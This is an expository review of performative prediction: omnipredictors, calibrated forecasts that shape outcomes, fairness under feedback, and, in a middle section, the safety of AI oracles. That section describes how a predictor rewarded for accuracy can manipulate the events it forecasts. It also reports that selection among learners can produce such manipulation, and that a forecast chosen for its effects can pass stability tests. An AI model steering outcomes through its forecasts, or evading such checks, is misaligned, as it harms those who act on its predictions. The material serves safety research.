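The algorithm, POI-Boost, starts with p̃ = ½ for every person and decision. It then looks for a loss and a rule that fail one of the tests. If it finds a pair, it shifts p̃ slightly for the decisions this rule would make, in the direction that narrows the gap, and tests again. It stops when every test passes.

In the example with two kinds of people, let the loss be 1 − y and let a test fail when the real loss and the loss implied by p̃ differ by 0.1 or more. The rule that matches decisions to people has a real loss of 0.3, but the initial p̃ implies 0.5. Two updates raise the estimates for matching decisions from 0.5 to 0.6 and then 0.7. The opposite rule has a real loss of 0.7, but p̃ still implies 0.5, so two more updates lower the estimates for mismatched decisions to 0.3. The predictor is now exactly right, and the learner can use it to find the matching rule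 if it wants y to be 1 or the opposite rule if it wants y to be 0.

The algorithm always stops, because each update brings p̃ closer to p*. With k possible decisions and losses between 0 and 1, the average squared distance to p*, summed over the decisions, starts at no more than k and falls by at least δ² with each update, so there are at most k/δ² updates. This limit is 200 in the example, where the algorithm needed only four. The size of the finished predictor depends on how complicated the losses and the rules in H are, not on how complicated people's responses are.

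That last claim depends on Kim and Perdomo computing the estimates for all k decisions together and reusing them, which makes the work grow only in proportion to the number of updates. An update may refer to a rule that an earlier version of p̃ recommended, and working out that recommendation requires the earlier estimates for all k decisions. If the program recomputed them separately, the work could double with every update when k = 2, reaching 2²⁰⁰ steps.

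The tests need the real risk of each rule, and the learner can estimate these from one randomized trial. If the trial assigns each of the k decisions with equal probability, the risk of a rule h is

k × the average of ℓ(x, ŷ, y), counting a record as 0 if h would not have chosen ŷ.

The records that count are a fair sample of what happens under h, because decisions were assigned at random. The same records can be used to evaluate any number of rules. For two decisions, ten losses and a million rules, Kim and Perdomo's formula gives a sample size of about 63,000 records to estimate all ten million risks to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. Testing the predictor's own recommendations takes more data, because they change after each update. In the simplest version of the algorithm, the total number of records grows like 1/δ⁴.

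This method needs the trial, but unlike the searches for an optimal model in a general distribution map, it needs no limit on the strength of the response and no assumption about its shape. A school would have to assign tutoring at random for a while and wait until the pupils had either graduated or dropped out. It could give tutoring more often to pupils who seem to need it, provided that it knows each pupil's probability of getting tutoring and every pupil has some chance of each decision. Kim and Perdomo leave open how to learn an omnipredictor from records without such randomness.

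The guarantee can also cover changes in the population that the predictions didn't cause. Suppose the share of poor pupils in a district rises from 20% to 40%. An average over the new population equals an average over the old one in which poor pupils have a weight of 2 and the others 0.75. If the algorithm also runs its tests with these weights, the finished predictor is an omnipredictor for both populations. The school needn't know which population it faces, because multiplying all of one pupil's losses by the same weight doesn't change which decision is best for that pupil. The guarantee assumes that each kind of pupil responds as before.

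### Forecasts that come true

An omnipredictor estimates what would happen after every possible decision. A forecaster may want something weaker, namely that the one forecast it announces turns out to be right. Perdomo makes this precise for a predictor that announces a probability p, possibly chosen at random, to a person with features x. The outcome y then follows in a way that may depend on both. The predictor is performatively multicalibrated within δ, with respect to a collection C of test functions, if

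|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ δ for every c in C.

Each test function checks whether the errors in a subset of the forecasts average to zero. How strict the condition is depends on which test functions are in the collection.

| Test functions | What the condition requires |
|---|---|
| Only c = 1 | The average forecast equals the average outcome |
| For each value v, a c that is 1 if p = v and 0 otherwise | Performative calibration: of the people told 30%, 30% have the outcome |
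| The same, within each of several groups | Performative multicalibration in its usual form: the 30% is right in every group |
| All bounded functions | Each forecast equals the true frequency for people with those features who receive it |

For yes-or-no outcomes, this is again outcome indistinguishability. Let A(x, p, y) be any test for distinguishing real outcomes from simulated ones that equal 1 with probability p. Changing y from 0 to 1 changes the test's value by c(x, p) = A(x, p, 1) − A(x, p, 0). The test's average on real outcomes therefore differs from its average on simulated ones by exactly E[c(x, p)(y − p)].

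Kim and Perdomo's predictor passes a test that compares its estimated response with the real response under many decision rules, including rules the learner has not deployed, and this leads to optimal decisions. Perdomo's predictor passes the same kind of test, applied to the announced forecast and the outcome that follows it, and this leads to stable decisions.

### The argument of 1954

The 1954 existence proofs of Simon and of Grunberg and Modigliani concern the weakest condition in the table, that the forecast match the outcome on average. Suppose the true frequency after a public forecast p is g(p), where g is continuous. Since g(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) ≤ 1, the graph of g meets the diagonal at some p, where g(p) = p.

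For example, suppose some voters desert a candidate who seems to be winning, so that a forecast vote share of p leads to an actual share of 0.78 − 0.5p. If the forecast is 60%, the candidate loses with 48%, and if it is 48%, the candidate wins with 54%. A forecast of 52% comes true because it leads to a share of 52%.

To find the crossing, the forecaster has to know g, and there may be no crossing if the reaction jumps. Perdomo's example of a jump is

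g(p) = p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and g(p) = p − 0.01 otherwise.

Every forecast is wrong by one percentage point. The graph lies above the diagonal up to 0.5 and below it afterwards, but never touches it.

### Replacing continuity with randomness

Perdomo gets around the jump by letting the forecaster randomize. In the example, the forecaster can announce 0.5 or 0.501 with equal probability. The event happens 51% of the time after the first forecast and 49.1% after the second, so its average frequency is 50.05%, the same as the average forecast.

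To find such forecasts without knowing the reaction, he uses K29, an algorithm that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. It makes one forecast at a time and receives each outcome before making the next forecast. For each test c in a finite collection, the algorithm keeps a running total E_c, the sum of c(x, p)(y − p) over all past forecasts. When a new person with features x arrives, it works as follows.

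1. For a candidate forecast p, let S(p) be the sum of c(x, p) × E_c over all the tests. A positive S(p) means, roughly, that past forecasts similar to this one were too low.
2. If S(1) is at least 0, announce 1. If S(0) is at most 0, announce 0.
3. Otherwise, S is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Search between them, halving the interval each time, for a p with S(p) = 0, and announce it.
4. Observe the outcome y and update the totals.

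Each round changes the sum of the squared totals by

2(y − p)S(p) + the sum of c(x, p)²(y − p)² over the tests.

The first term is never positive, whatever the outcome. If p = 1, then y − p is at most 0 and S(p) is at least 0. If p = 0, the signs are reversed, and otherwise S(p) = 0. If the tests take values between −1 and 1, the second term is at most the number of tests. After n rounds, no total can therefore exceed √(n × number of tests), so the average error on each test shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

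Like the 1954 argument, the third step relies on a continuous function having a zero, but here the function is S, which the learner builds from tests it chooses. The tests must be continuous in p, but the population can react in any way.

The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, including outcomes that the forecasts cause. The final predictor picks one of the n past rounds at random and forecasts as the algorithm would have in that round. Farina and Perdomo use the same conversion to get stable mixtures for arbitrary data. With 100 tests and a million rounds, Perdomo's bound on the remaining error is about 0.02, with 95% confidence.

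A million forecasts may be easy to collect when predicting clicks on a website. When predicting dropout, the algorithm would have to wait years for each outcome before making the next forecast, and the theorem doesn't cover forecasts made in parallel.

### Calibrated forecasts with a high loss

Perdomo uses the same jump to argue that calibrated forecasts can be undesirable. As the second forecast approaches 0.5, the errors cancel more closely under every continuous test. But the squared-error loss is about 0.25, the same as for a forecaster who knows nothing and always says 50%. No fixed forecast has a performative risk above 0.2501, so the calibrated predictor is nearly the worst available. Always announcing 100% makes the event happen 99% of the time, with a loss of 0.01. Always announcing 0% gives the same loss.

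His theorem shows only that some calibrated predictor can be this bad, but in this example every predictor that meets a strict standard of calibration is this bad. Errors of plus and minus one point can cancel under every continuous test only if the forecasts lie just below and just above 0.5. Under a looser standard that tests only the overall average, K29 avoids the problem by announcing 100% until the event fails to happen, then 0% until it happens, and so on. Each run lasts 100 rounds on average, and the loss is 0.01.

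Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must steer the data as well as forecast them. This follows if the goal is low squared error, as in his comparison. But a reader who only wants to know how likely the event is gives up almost nothing by using the calibrated forecast, which is off by about one percentage point. The forecast of 100% is off by the same amount, and it has a lower squared error only because it makes the event nearly certain.

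The continuity of the tests matters more when the jump is large. The earlier even mix of 0.49 and 0.5 nearly passes any test that changes little between those two forecasts, although each forecast is off by about 0.5.

### Calibration, stability and optimality in one example

This made-up example has two equally large groups of pupils. When a pupil's forecast probability of dropping out is p, the actual probability is 0.15 + 0.25p in group A and 0.45 + 0.25p in group B, perhaps because a high forecast discourages pupils and teachers. The table compares four ways of forecasting.

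| Forecasting rule | Group A: forecast, actual | Group B: forecast, actual | Squared error | Pupils who drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast for everyone | 40%, 25% | 40%, 55% | 0.240 | 40% |
| Right for each group | 20%, 20% | 60%, 60% | 0.200 | 40% |
| Lowest squared error | 5%, 16.25% | 65%, 61.25% | 0.194 | 38.75% |
| Fewest dropouts | 0%, 15% | 0%, 45% | 0.300 | 30% |

The first rule is performatively calibrated, since 40% of the pupils who get a forecast of 40% drop out. Under squared error, it is stable among rules that give everyone the same forecast, but not among rules that can treat the groups differently, because forecasts of 25% and 55% would fit the data it induces better. Calibration implies stability only if the tests cover the rival models, so Perdomo's theorem linking the two, described earlier, includes a test for each rival. If the predictor passes every test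 to within δ, no rival's loss is more than 2δ lower, where the loss is half the squared error.

Conversely, stability implies calibration if the model class can give each group its own forecast and the loss is strictly proper, meaning that only the true frequency minimizes the expected loss. Squared error is strictly proper, and the second rule is then the only stable one. Absolute error is not, and under it group B has stable forecasts of 0%, after which 45% drop out, and 100%, after which 70% drop out.

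The third rule is optimal for squared error but is neither calibrated nor stable. If the forecasts had no effect, it would be the same as the second rule. The fourth rule is optimal for a loss that counts dropouts and ignores the forecast. Every rule is stable under that loss, as under the earlier loss ℓ = −y.

The four rules also require different information. A learner can reach the second with K29, using only the outcomes of the forecasts it announces. The third and fourth depend on how pupils would respond to other forecasts. An omnipredictor that passed its tests for both losses would supply rules that do about as well as the third and fourth.

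## Whether aiming at stability removes the incentive to manipulate

One proposal for safer advanced AI is to build oracles, systems that only answer questions about the world. But people act on the answers, so an oracle can affect the events it predicts. If its developers reward it for accuracy, it can get more reward by giving answers that make the world easier to predict.

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is exactly 70%. These patients then get no extra care, 90% of them die, and the expected error is 0.13. A prediction above 70% would cut their risk to 20%, but the expected error would be at least 0.41 because the prediction would be far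 above the actual risk.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an AI model trained to make stable predictions could be safer. The case for this rests on three claims:

- A predictor that minimizes performative risk gains from influencing outcomes.
- A predictor that aims at stability gains nothing from influencing them.
- Ordinary training aims at stability.

If all three were true, developers could avoid manipulation by training predictors in the usual way.

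### How much influence pays

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule always rewards honesty most, and they also bound how dishonest the best-scoring report can be. Take a yes-or-no event scored by squared error, and let L be the most its probability can change per unit of change in the forecast. The best-scoring forecast then differs from the resulting probability by at most L times the forecast's distance from 50%. With L = 0.2, a best-scoring forecast of 80% is off by at most 6 percentage points. The bound grows with the distance from 50% because a flipped outcome changes the loss more when the forecast is extreme.

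In simulations with two outcomes and a linear response, the largest error matched the bound for every L up to 0.5. The error fell under stronger influence because a forecast can't go below 0% or above 100% and the outcome follows it more closely.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using 948 random matrices as linear responses. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities, about the distance produced by overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by the same amount. Its average distance from the honest forecast was 0.15. Because the responses were random, the simulation shows that sizeable errors are possible but doesn't estimate how large they would be for a real forecaster.

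Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that keep the error of the best-scoring report as small as the designer likes, provided that L has a known bound. These rules penalize errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With L = 0.5 and an allowed error of 0.01, a small error near a probability of 2/3 is penalized about 360 times as heavily as the same error near 1/2, so a model trained this way might predict badly near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar imbalance. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

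This analysis assumes an expert who knows how the world would react to each report and picks the one with the best expected score. It shows which report the score rewards, but a trained system may not find that report.

### What a stable predictor still does

Stability compares predictions on the same outcomes, so a learner is not rewarded for having changed those outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that other setups with this feature, including prediction markets in which each trader has little weight, also lead to honest or nearly honest predictions.

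Aiming at stability therefore removes the reward for influence, but a stable prediction still changes what people do. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former, since people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments. But because a stable predictor has no incentive to influence people either way, it also has no incentive to avoid harming them.

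A prediction can also be stable without coming from a training process that aims at stability. In the earlier bank example, forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would each be accurate once announced. A system that aims to cause a run could announce 90% and pass any test of stability. Such a test detects a predictor that manipulates people with false forecasts, but not one that chooses among accurate forecasts for their effects. Ruling that out requires knowing how the system arrived at its forecast.

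### Where training departs from stability

Training usually uses gradient descent on recorded data, which follows only the learning part of the gradient. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this is enough to keep a learner from exploiting its influence. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and revealed if the learner would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training.

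In one supervised learning test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero in the next round. Predicting (0, 0) is stable. Predicting just above 0.5 for the second number adds 0.25 to the squared error but eliminates the first number's variance in the next round. If that variance is above 0.25, the manipulative prediction has the lower performative risk.

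Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often made the manipulative prediction. The loss function was the same in both cases, but selection compares learners by their losses after their own predictions have affected the data, so it rewards learners for influencing the data.

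Another test shows that a learner can come to favor future rewards even without selection among learners. The learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting adds ½ to its current reward, while cooperating adds 1 to its next reward. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximize only its current reward, so it should always defect. Yet Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Because the learner usually repeated its last choice, most of the rounds in which it cooperated followed another round of cooperation, and so had higher rewards.

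They also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article on a topic raises a user's interest in it, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Above 60% accuracy, it changed users more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Ordinary training changed them too, since any recommender in the simulation influences its users.

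As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated learners through separate copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation. All the environments are toys designed to make the incentive easy to exploit, so the results can't show how often real systems exploit it. They do refute the idea that a loss function alone determines whether a learner manipulates.

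A developer can reveal the same incentive without a special algorithm. Suppose a company releases two models to separate groups of users and keeps the one with the lower loss. In the biased coin example, it would keep the optimal model, but scoring both models on the same records would favour the stable one.

Hudson lists four ways a predictor might come to exploit its influence even though no gradient runs through the outcomes. One is selection of this kind, including economic competition between AI developers. The others are search over candidate predictions, generalization from historical data, and development methods that don't use gradient updates.

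A system that searches may predict how each candidate answer will score after people have reacted to it, then announce the best one. The search itself minimizes performative risk, regardless of how the developer trained the underlying model. The hospital's predictor would find 70% this way.

Generalization is harder to assess. On historical data that the model did not influence, a model that outputs its forecast and one that outputs whichever answer will score best have the same loss. They differ only after deployment, so the developer can't use historical data to determine which kind training has produced. Neither Hudson nor Krueger and colleagues test how often training produces the second kind.

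Developers design some training to reward influence. For example, they commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them. The claim that ordinary training aims at stability is therefore true of gradient descent on recorded data, but not of the whole process by which companies build and choose AI systems.

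Hudson proposes a score under which even a predictor that searches gains nothing from influencing the outcome. The hospital asks two predictors for the risk of death with and without extra care, and scores each by its accuracy minus the other's. Deaths are easier to predict without extra care, because the lowest possible squared error is 0.09 instead of 0.16, but this helps both predictors equally, so it cancels out. If one predictor falsely reports a high risk with extra care, the other can report 20%. The hospital then chooses extra care, and the honest predictor gets the better score. Hudson's proofs assume that both predictors know the true probabilities, and the supporting experiments use a toy environment.

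### Never scoring a predictor on its effect

Other researchers want to keep the effect of an answer out of the score altogether. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle. Its developers occasionally erase an answer before anyone reads it, and they score the oracle only on the erased answers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a causal diagram to show that the actual state of the world then has no effect on the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that state.

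Predicting what would happen if nobody read the answer makes the answer less accurate when people do read it. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's experiment, an oracle forecasts company profits. Publishing a forecast changes the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 100 without a forecast, a perfectly trained oracle forecasts 100, but the company then earns 130. Only a forecast of 175 would come true. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the answer describes the wrong world, since someone who has read it cannot be in the world where nobody did. This matters less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true.

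LawZero, an AI safety organization founded by Yoshua Bengio, takes a different approach in its design for a system called the Scientist AI. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, requires that neither the finished estimator nor any update to it depend on which effects of its predictions someone would prefer. This condition, called consequence invariance, rules out ordinary reinforcement learning and any training for expected future performance. During training, the developers ask what probability an event would have if the estimator answered q, for several values of q.

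For the hospital's patients, the correct reply is a 90% risk of death for every q up to 70%, and 20% for every higher q. The estimator can be correct for every q at once. Its loss doesn't depend on which q the hospital eventually sees, so steering the hospital can't reduce that loss.

The estimator learns how people react, much like the omnipredictor of Kim and Perdomo, so its target is neither stability nor optimality. Someone who knows the reaction can compute both the stable and the optimal answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) leaves the choice to a separate program called the Scaffold. It looks for an answer q that the estimator would still give after accounting for the effect of announcing q, which makes q a stable forecast. If there is none, the Scaffold can choose the answer with the smallest discrepancy.

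The hospital has no stable forecast, and the approaches lead to very different results there.

| Approach | Announced risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize performative risk | 70% | No extra care, 90% die |
| Retrain in the hope of reaching stability | 90% and 20% in turn | Extra care in every other round |
| Predict the risk if nobody reads the answer | 90% | Extra care, 20% die |
| LawZero's estimator, with the smallest discrepancy | 70% | No extra care, 90% die |

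The estimator has no incentive to manipulate, but a mechanical rule for choosing what to announce still picks the answer that leads to the most deaths. The discrepancy is 20 percentage points for an announcement of 70% and at least 50 points for any higher announcement. The counterfactual oracle does best because the hospital's policy treats a prediction as the risk a patient would face without extra care. The hospital would do as well if it could see the estimator's reply for every possible announcement q and choose for itself.

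### The formal safety argument

Bengio and colleagues turn consequence invariance into requirements on training. They train the estimator on a fixed data set and treat its announced answers as interventions, meaning actions that can change the future but carry no information about the past. Training must not reward, penalize or select a version of the estimator because of what its answers cause. This rules out the kind of population-based training that Krueger and colleagues tested, as well as the company's choice between two released models. Outcomes that follow an answer can be used only in a later training run, as ordinary observations.

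A guardrail also uses the estimator to predict the harm from announcing an answer, and withholds the answer if the predicted harm is too far above the harm from staying silent. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind this guardrail, it would cause a specified harm with a probability above a set threshold. Bengio and colleagues prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

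R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous at every level of loss and training could raise that share a thousandfold, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are illustrative, since the theorem does not give values for R or C.

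The inequality is simple algebra, so the safety case depends on the arguments that both factors, R and C, are small. R should be small because causing a serious and difficult harm takes many coordinated errors, or very large ones, which random predictors rarely make. C should be small because consequence invariance leaves training no direct signal that favours dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident, if some feature that lowers the loss happened to correlate with dangerousness. Bengio and colleagues assume that this effect is limited, and that nobody has chosen the data or the prior beliefs to bring about harm.

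They exclude deliberate misuse, interactions among several such predictors, and honest mistakes caused by too little data. The argument about coordinated errors gives little reason to rule out steering with a single forecast. A 90% forecast of a bank run contains no error if the run happens, so only the guardrail or the Scaffold's rules could stop such a forecast.

The method also needs the estimator to be correct about what would happen after answers it never gives. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that ensuring this "remains an open problem". If the hospital always receives a prediction of 70%, its records show that 90% of these patients die, but not what would happen after a higher prediction. An estimator would fit those records perfectly even if it wrongly calculated that 90% would still die after a higher prediction. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding toy situations in which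 predictions affect outcomes to the training data, but it is unknown whether the skill would carry over to hospitals or elections. Random trials like those of Kim and Perdomo could supply the missing data for repeated decisions, but not for a one-off event.

### Choosing among forecasts that come true

When several forecasts would each come true if announced, choosing one also influences the outcome. Heitzig describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would all come true, so the choice of forecast also determines how the startup will probably fare. A rule that picks the forecast with the lowest loss favours predictable futures. Under retraining, the starting model can determine which forecast results, so whoever chooses that model can steer the outcome without announcing anything false.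 Bengio and colleagues have the Scaffold choose by written criteria, such as the lowest predicted harm. This also steers the outcome, but others can audit the criteria and object to them.

Heitzig proposes that the oracle announce a set of probabilities determined by a rule, so that it has no choice over its answer. The rule selects the smallest set with two properties: whichever part of the set a reader adopts, the resulting probability is in the set, and every probability in the set results from a reader adopting some part of it. Heitzig proves that a smallest set always exists. In a worked version of the startup example, the founder's chance of success is 40% if the oracle gives no answer. The smallest set covers about 10% to 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling forecast covers everything from 10% to 90%.

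Heitzig calls the choice between these two versions a real modelling decision. If the designers choose the smallest set, the founder's chance of success is at most about 40% however she reads the answer. If they choose the wider set, her chance stays near 41% when she takes the set as a whole, but she can also settle on 90%.

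## Whether stable predictions are good for the people predicted

A predictor can harm people even when it isn't rewarded for doing so. How its developers train, select and score it determines whether it is rewarded for influencing people. Whether that influence is bad for them depends on what happens to them after each prediction, which stability and optimality take into account only if the loss includes it.

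### A bank with two stable predictions

For example, a bank whose applicants all look alike predicts the same risk of default for each of them. If the predicted risk is at most 30%, the bank charges a normal interest rate and 10% of borrowers default. If the predicted risk is higher, it charges a rate that few can afford, and 99% default.

| Predicted risk | Borrowers who default | Squared-error risk | Stable |
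|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.0900 | Yes |
| 30% | 10% | 0.1300 | No |
| 31% | 99% | 0.4723 | No |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 | Yes |

Retraining stays on the side where it started and settles after one round. A first prediction of 30% leads to 10%, and a first prediction of 31% leads to 99%. If the bank trained its first model on records from a recession in which 35% of borrowers defaulted, it would push nearly all its borrowers into default, and each year's records would confirm the prediction. The records would not show that the same people could have repaid at the normal rate.

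The performatively optimal prediction is 99% wherever the bank starts, because a nearly certain default is easier to predict than an occasional one. If only 85% of borrowers defaulted at the high rate, the lowest risk among predictions that lead to that rate would be 0.1275, and the optimum would switch to 10%. It would switch because an 85% default rate is harder to predict than a 10% one, regardless of the borrowers' interests.

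A bank can reach 99% either by retraining or by searching for the optimum. Only the search rewards the bank for causing defaults, but the borrowers are equally badly off in both cases.

When the response is weaker, the optimal prediction can be better for borrowers. Suppose the default rate is 10% plus half the predicted risk. The only stable prediction is 20%, which leads to a default rate of 20%. The optimal prediction is 0%, which is false but keeps the default rate at 10%. So neither criterion is reliably better for borrowers.

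### Forecasts that stop people from cooperating

In *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025) study people whose welfare depends on each other's actions. In their game, a group can avert a shared disaster if enough members contribute. In their simulations, each person starts with 1 unit, and contributing costs 0.2. If too few contribute, everyone has a 0.4 probability of losing their unit. A person therefore gains by contributing only if the group is exactly one contributor short.

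A central predictor announces how likely each person is to contribute. People also have their own expectations about their neighbours, and they use Bayes' rule to update how much they trust the predictor. For example, suppose someone trusts the predictor and their own expectation equally, and the predictor gives a neighbour a 40% chance of contributing while they expect 80%. Their trust in the predictor falls from 50% to 33% if the neighbour contributes and rises to 75% if the neighbour doesn't.

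Góis and colleagues first analyse retraining when everyone belongs to one group and fully trusts the predictor. The predictor forecasts who will contribute, and after each round its new forecast is what people just did. For example, a group of 20 people might need 10 contributors.

- If the forecast names exactly 10 people, it comes true. Each of them sees that the group needs their contribution, and the others see that it doesn't need theirs.
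- If the forecast names 9 people, the other 11 all contribute, each believing they are the missing tenth, and the 9 stop. The next forecast names those 11, so nobody thinks their own contribution matters and nobody contributes.
- After any other forecast, nobody contributes. The predictor then forecasts that nobody will, and this comes true in every later round.

If the first forecast is equally likely to name any number of people from 0 to 20, retraining ends with no contributors in 20 cases out of 21. With 100 people and a threshold of 50, this happens in 100 cases out of 101. Góis and colleagues prove that in general its probability is at least 1 minus a term inversely proportional to the number of people. They describe this outcome as minimal welfare, treating the cost of contributing in vain as negligible. In the 20-person example, the average payoff is 0.6 when nobody contributes and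 0.9 when exactly 10 people do. Forecasts of 0 and 10 contributors are both perfectly accurate, so both are stable and optimal, and a learner who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer either.

The probability is so high partly because these people contribute only when exactly one contributor is missing, and they all change their minds at once. Real people may be less calculating, and the paper's tests are all simulations. In simulated networks where people have different neighbours, retraining also led to little cooperation most of the time, and more often as the network grew, although it often cycled between states instead of settling into one.

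The researchers then trained a neural network to make forecasts that help groups reach the threshold. It had access to people's decision rule, which a real forecaster would not have. On networks of 20 people, forecasters trained for accuracy produced very little cooperation unless the threshold was as low as 20% or 30%. Forecasters trained for welfare kept cooperation from collapsing but were less accurate. Even the welfare-trained forecasters achieved little when the threshold was close to but below 100%.

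A chain of three people shows why accuracy can suffer. Each person at an end is in a group of two with the middle person, and that group succeeds only if both contribute. The middle person's group includes all three people and needs only two contributors. No true forecast makes all three groups succeed, because the middle person has no reason to contribute if both ends do. If the forecaster says that one end will probably not contribute, the middle person contributes, and so does everyone else. But this forecast is misleading, so the middle person trusts the forecaster less each time. Depending on how much the forecaster values future rounds, its best way to restore trust can be to forecast that nobody will contribute. That forecast comes true, and all three groups fail in that round.

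### Who bears the errors

The performative risk is an average, so it can be low even when the loss for a small group is high. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe, 2022) simulated 30 rounds of retraining on a population that was 80% group A and 20% group B. A linear model could classify either group perfectly, but not both at once. The paper compared ordinary retraining with a robust version, which gives more weight to people the model predicts badly and doesn't require data on group membership. The table shows accuracy for the weakest reaction tested, ε = 0.01.

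| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 89.3% | 54.0% | 83.4% |
| Robust retraining | 68.7% | 67.0% | 68.4% |

Robust retraining nearly closed the gap, mostly by making predictions worse for group A. The experiment provides little evidence about feedback, because group B's accuracy under ordinary retraining was 54.0% at both ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.5. The gap seems to come from fitting one line to two groups, and ordinary retraining did not fix it.

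*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) addresses the problem that many fairness criteria compare a predictor's error rates across groups, and these rates change once predictions affect outcomes. For example, suppose two groups have 100 pupils each, and without help 50 in each would drop out of school. In each group, a predictor flags 40 of those 50 and 10 of the others. The flagged pupils get tutoring, which keeps 20 of the 40 flagged likely dropouts in school in group A and none in group B. In group A, 30 pupils now drop out, and the predictor flagged 20 of them, or 67%. In group B, 50 still drop out, and it flagged 40 of them, or 80%. By this measure the predictor has become worse for group A, even though only group A benefited from the tutoring.

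*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines how feedback itself creates gaps between groups. It uses the variant of the theory with memory, where new data also depend on the old. In its first example, a platform predicts a single number for everyone. The correct number is 1 for group A, which makes up 70% of users, and 0 for group B. Users leave if the platform serves them worse than the other group.

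The best single prediction equals group A's share, so it starts at 0.7, with a squared error of 0.09 for group A and 0.49 for group B. A tenth of the difference between these errors, 0.04, moves from group B's share to group A's, which becomes 74%. The next prediction, 0.74, is even worse for group B. Group A's share then rises to 78.8%, 84.6%, 91.5% and 99.8%, after which group B is gone. The platform's average loss falls from 0.21 to 0 because the users it predicted badly are no longer in the data.

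In their second example, applicants game a classifier by raising their scores. The original scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and applicants who start with at least 0.5 are qualified. Group A, 70% of the population, can raise its scores far more easily than group B. Retraining moves the threshold up to 0.625, which exactly cancels group A's gaming, so the classifier classifies all of its members correctly. Members of group B barely raise their scores, and the classifier rejects nearly a quarter of the qualified ones.

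Jin and colleagues also show that common remedies, such as penalizing the difference between the groups' losses or optimizing for the worst case, can stop retraining from converging. Peet-Pare and colleagues had proved that robust retraining converges if the worst-case data change smoothly with the model. Jin and colleagues propose penalties and weights designed to let retraining converge, and prove that these reduce the gaps.

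Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, instead treat the influence of predictions as something policymakers can use. On fixed data, a classifier generally can't satisfy several fairness criteria at once if the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs. A policymaker who can steer the population may reduce that difference, and the criteria can then stop conflicting.

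### Putting welfare into the objective

Somerstep and colleagues' approach requires the learner to aim for particular effects. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi calls this the appraisal view, on which people should judge a model partly by its consequences, such as the deaths a pandemic forecast prevents. On the opposing mitigation view, modellers should anticipate people's reaction and publish a prediction that remains accurate after it. According to Fybish and Susnjak, Khosrowi finds neither view satisfactory, because appraisal may let values shape models in ways that undermine their credibility, and mitigation may give up the benefits of influencing people.

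In the bank example, appraisal could mean adding a penalty w to the loss for each default. Predicting 10% then has risk 0.09 + 0.1w and predicting 99% has risk 0.0099 + 0.99w, so 10% becomes optimal once w exceeds 0.09. But both predictions are stable for every w. As with the earlier loss −y, the penalty therefore affects only a learner who aims at optimality, and that aim brings an incentive to influence people.

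Accuracy is not a neutral alternative either. Perdomo showed that calibrated predictions can have nearly the highest possible squared error, and the bank's prediction of 99% shows that a disaster can occur even when squared error is very low. Góis and colleagues argue that ignoring the effects of predictions may do more harm than considering them. They reject deliberately false predictions as unethical, but their forecaster, which is trained to improve welfare, still gives up accuracy.

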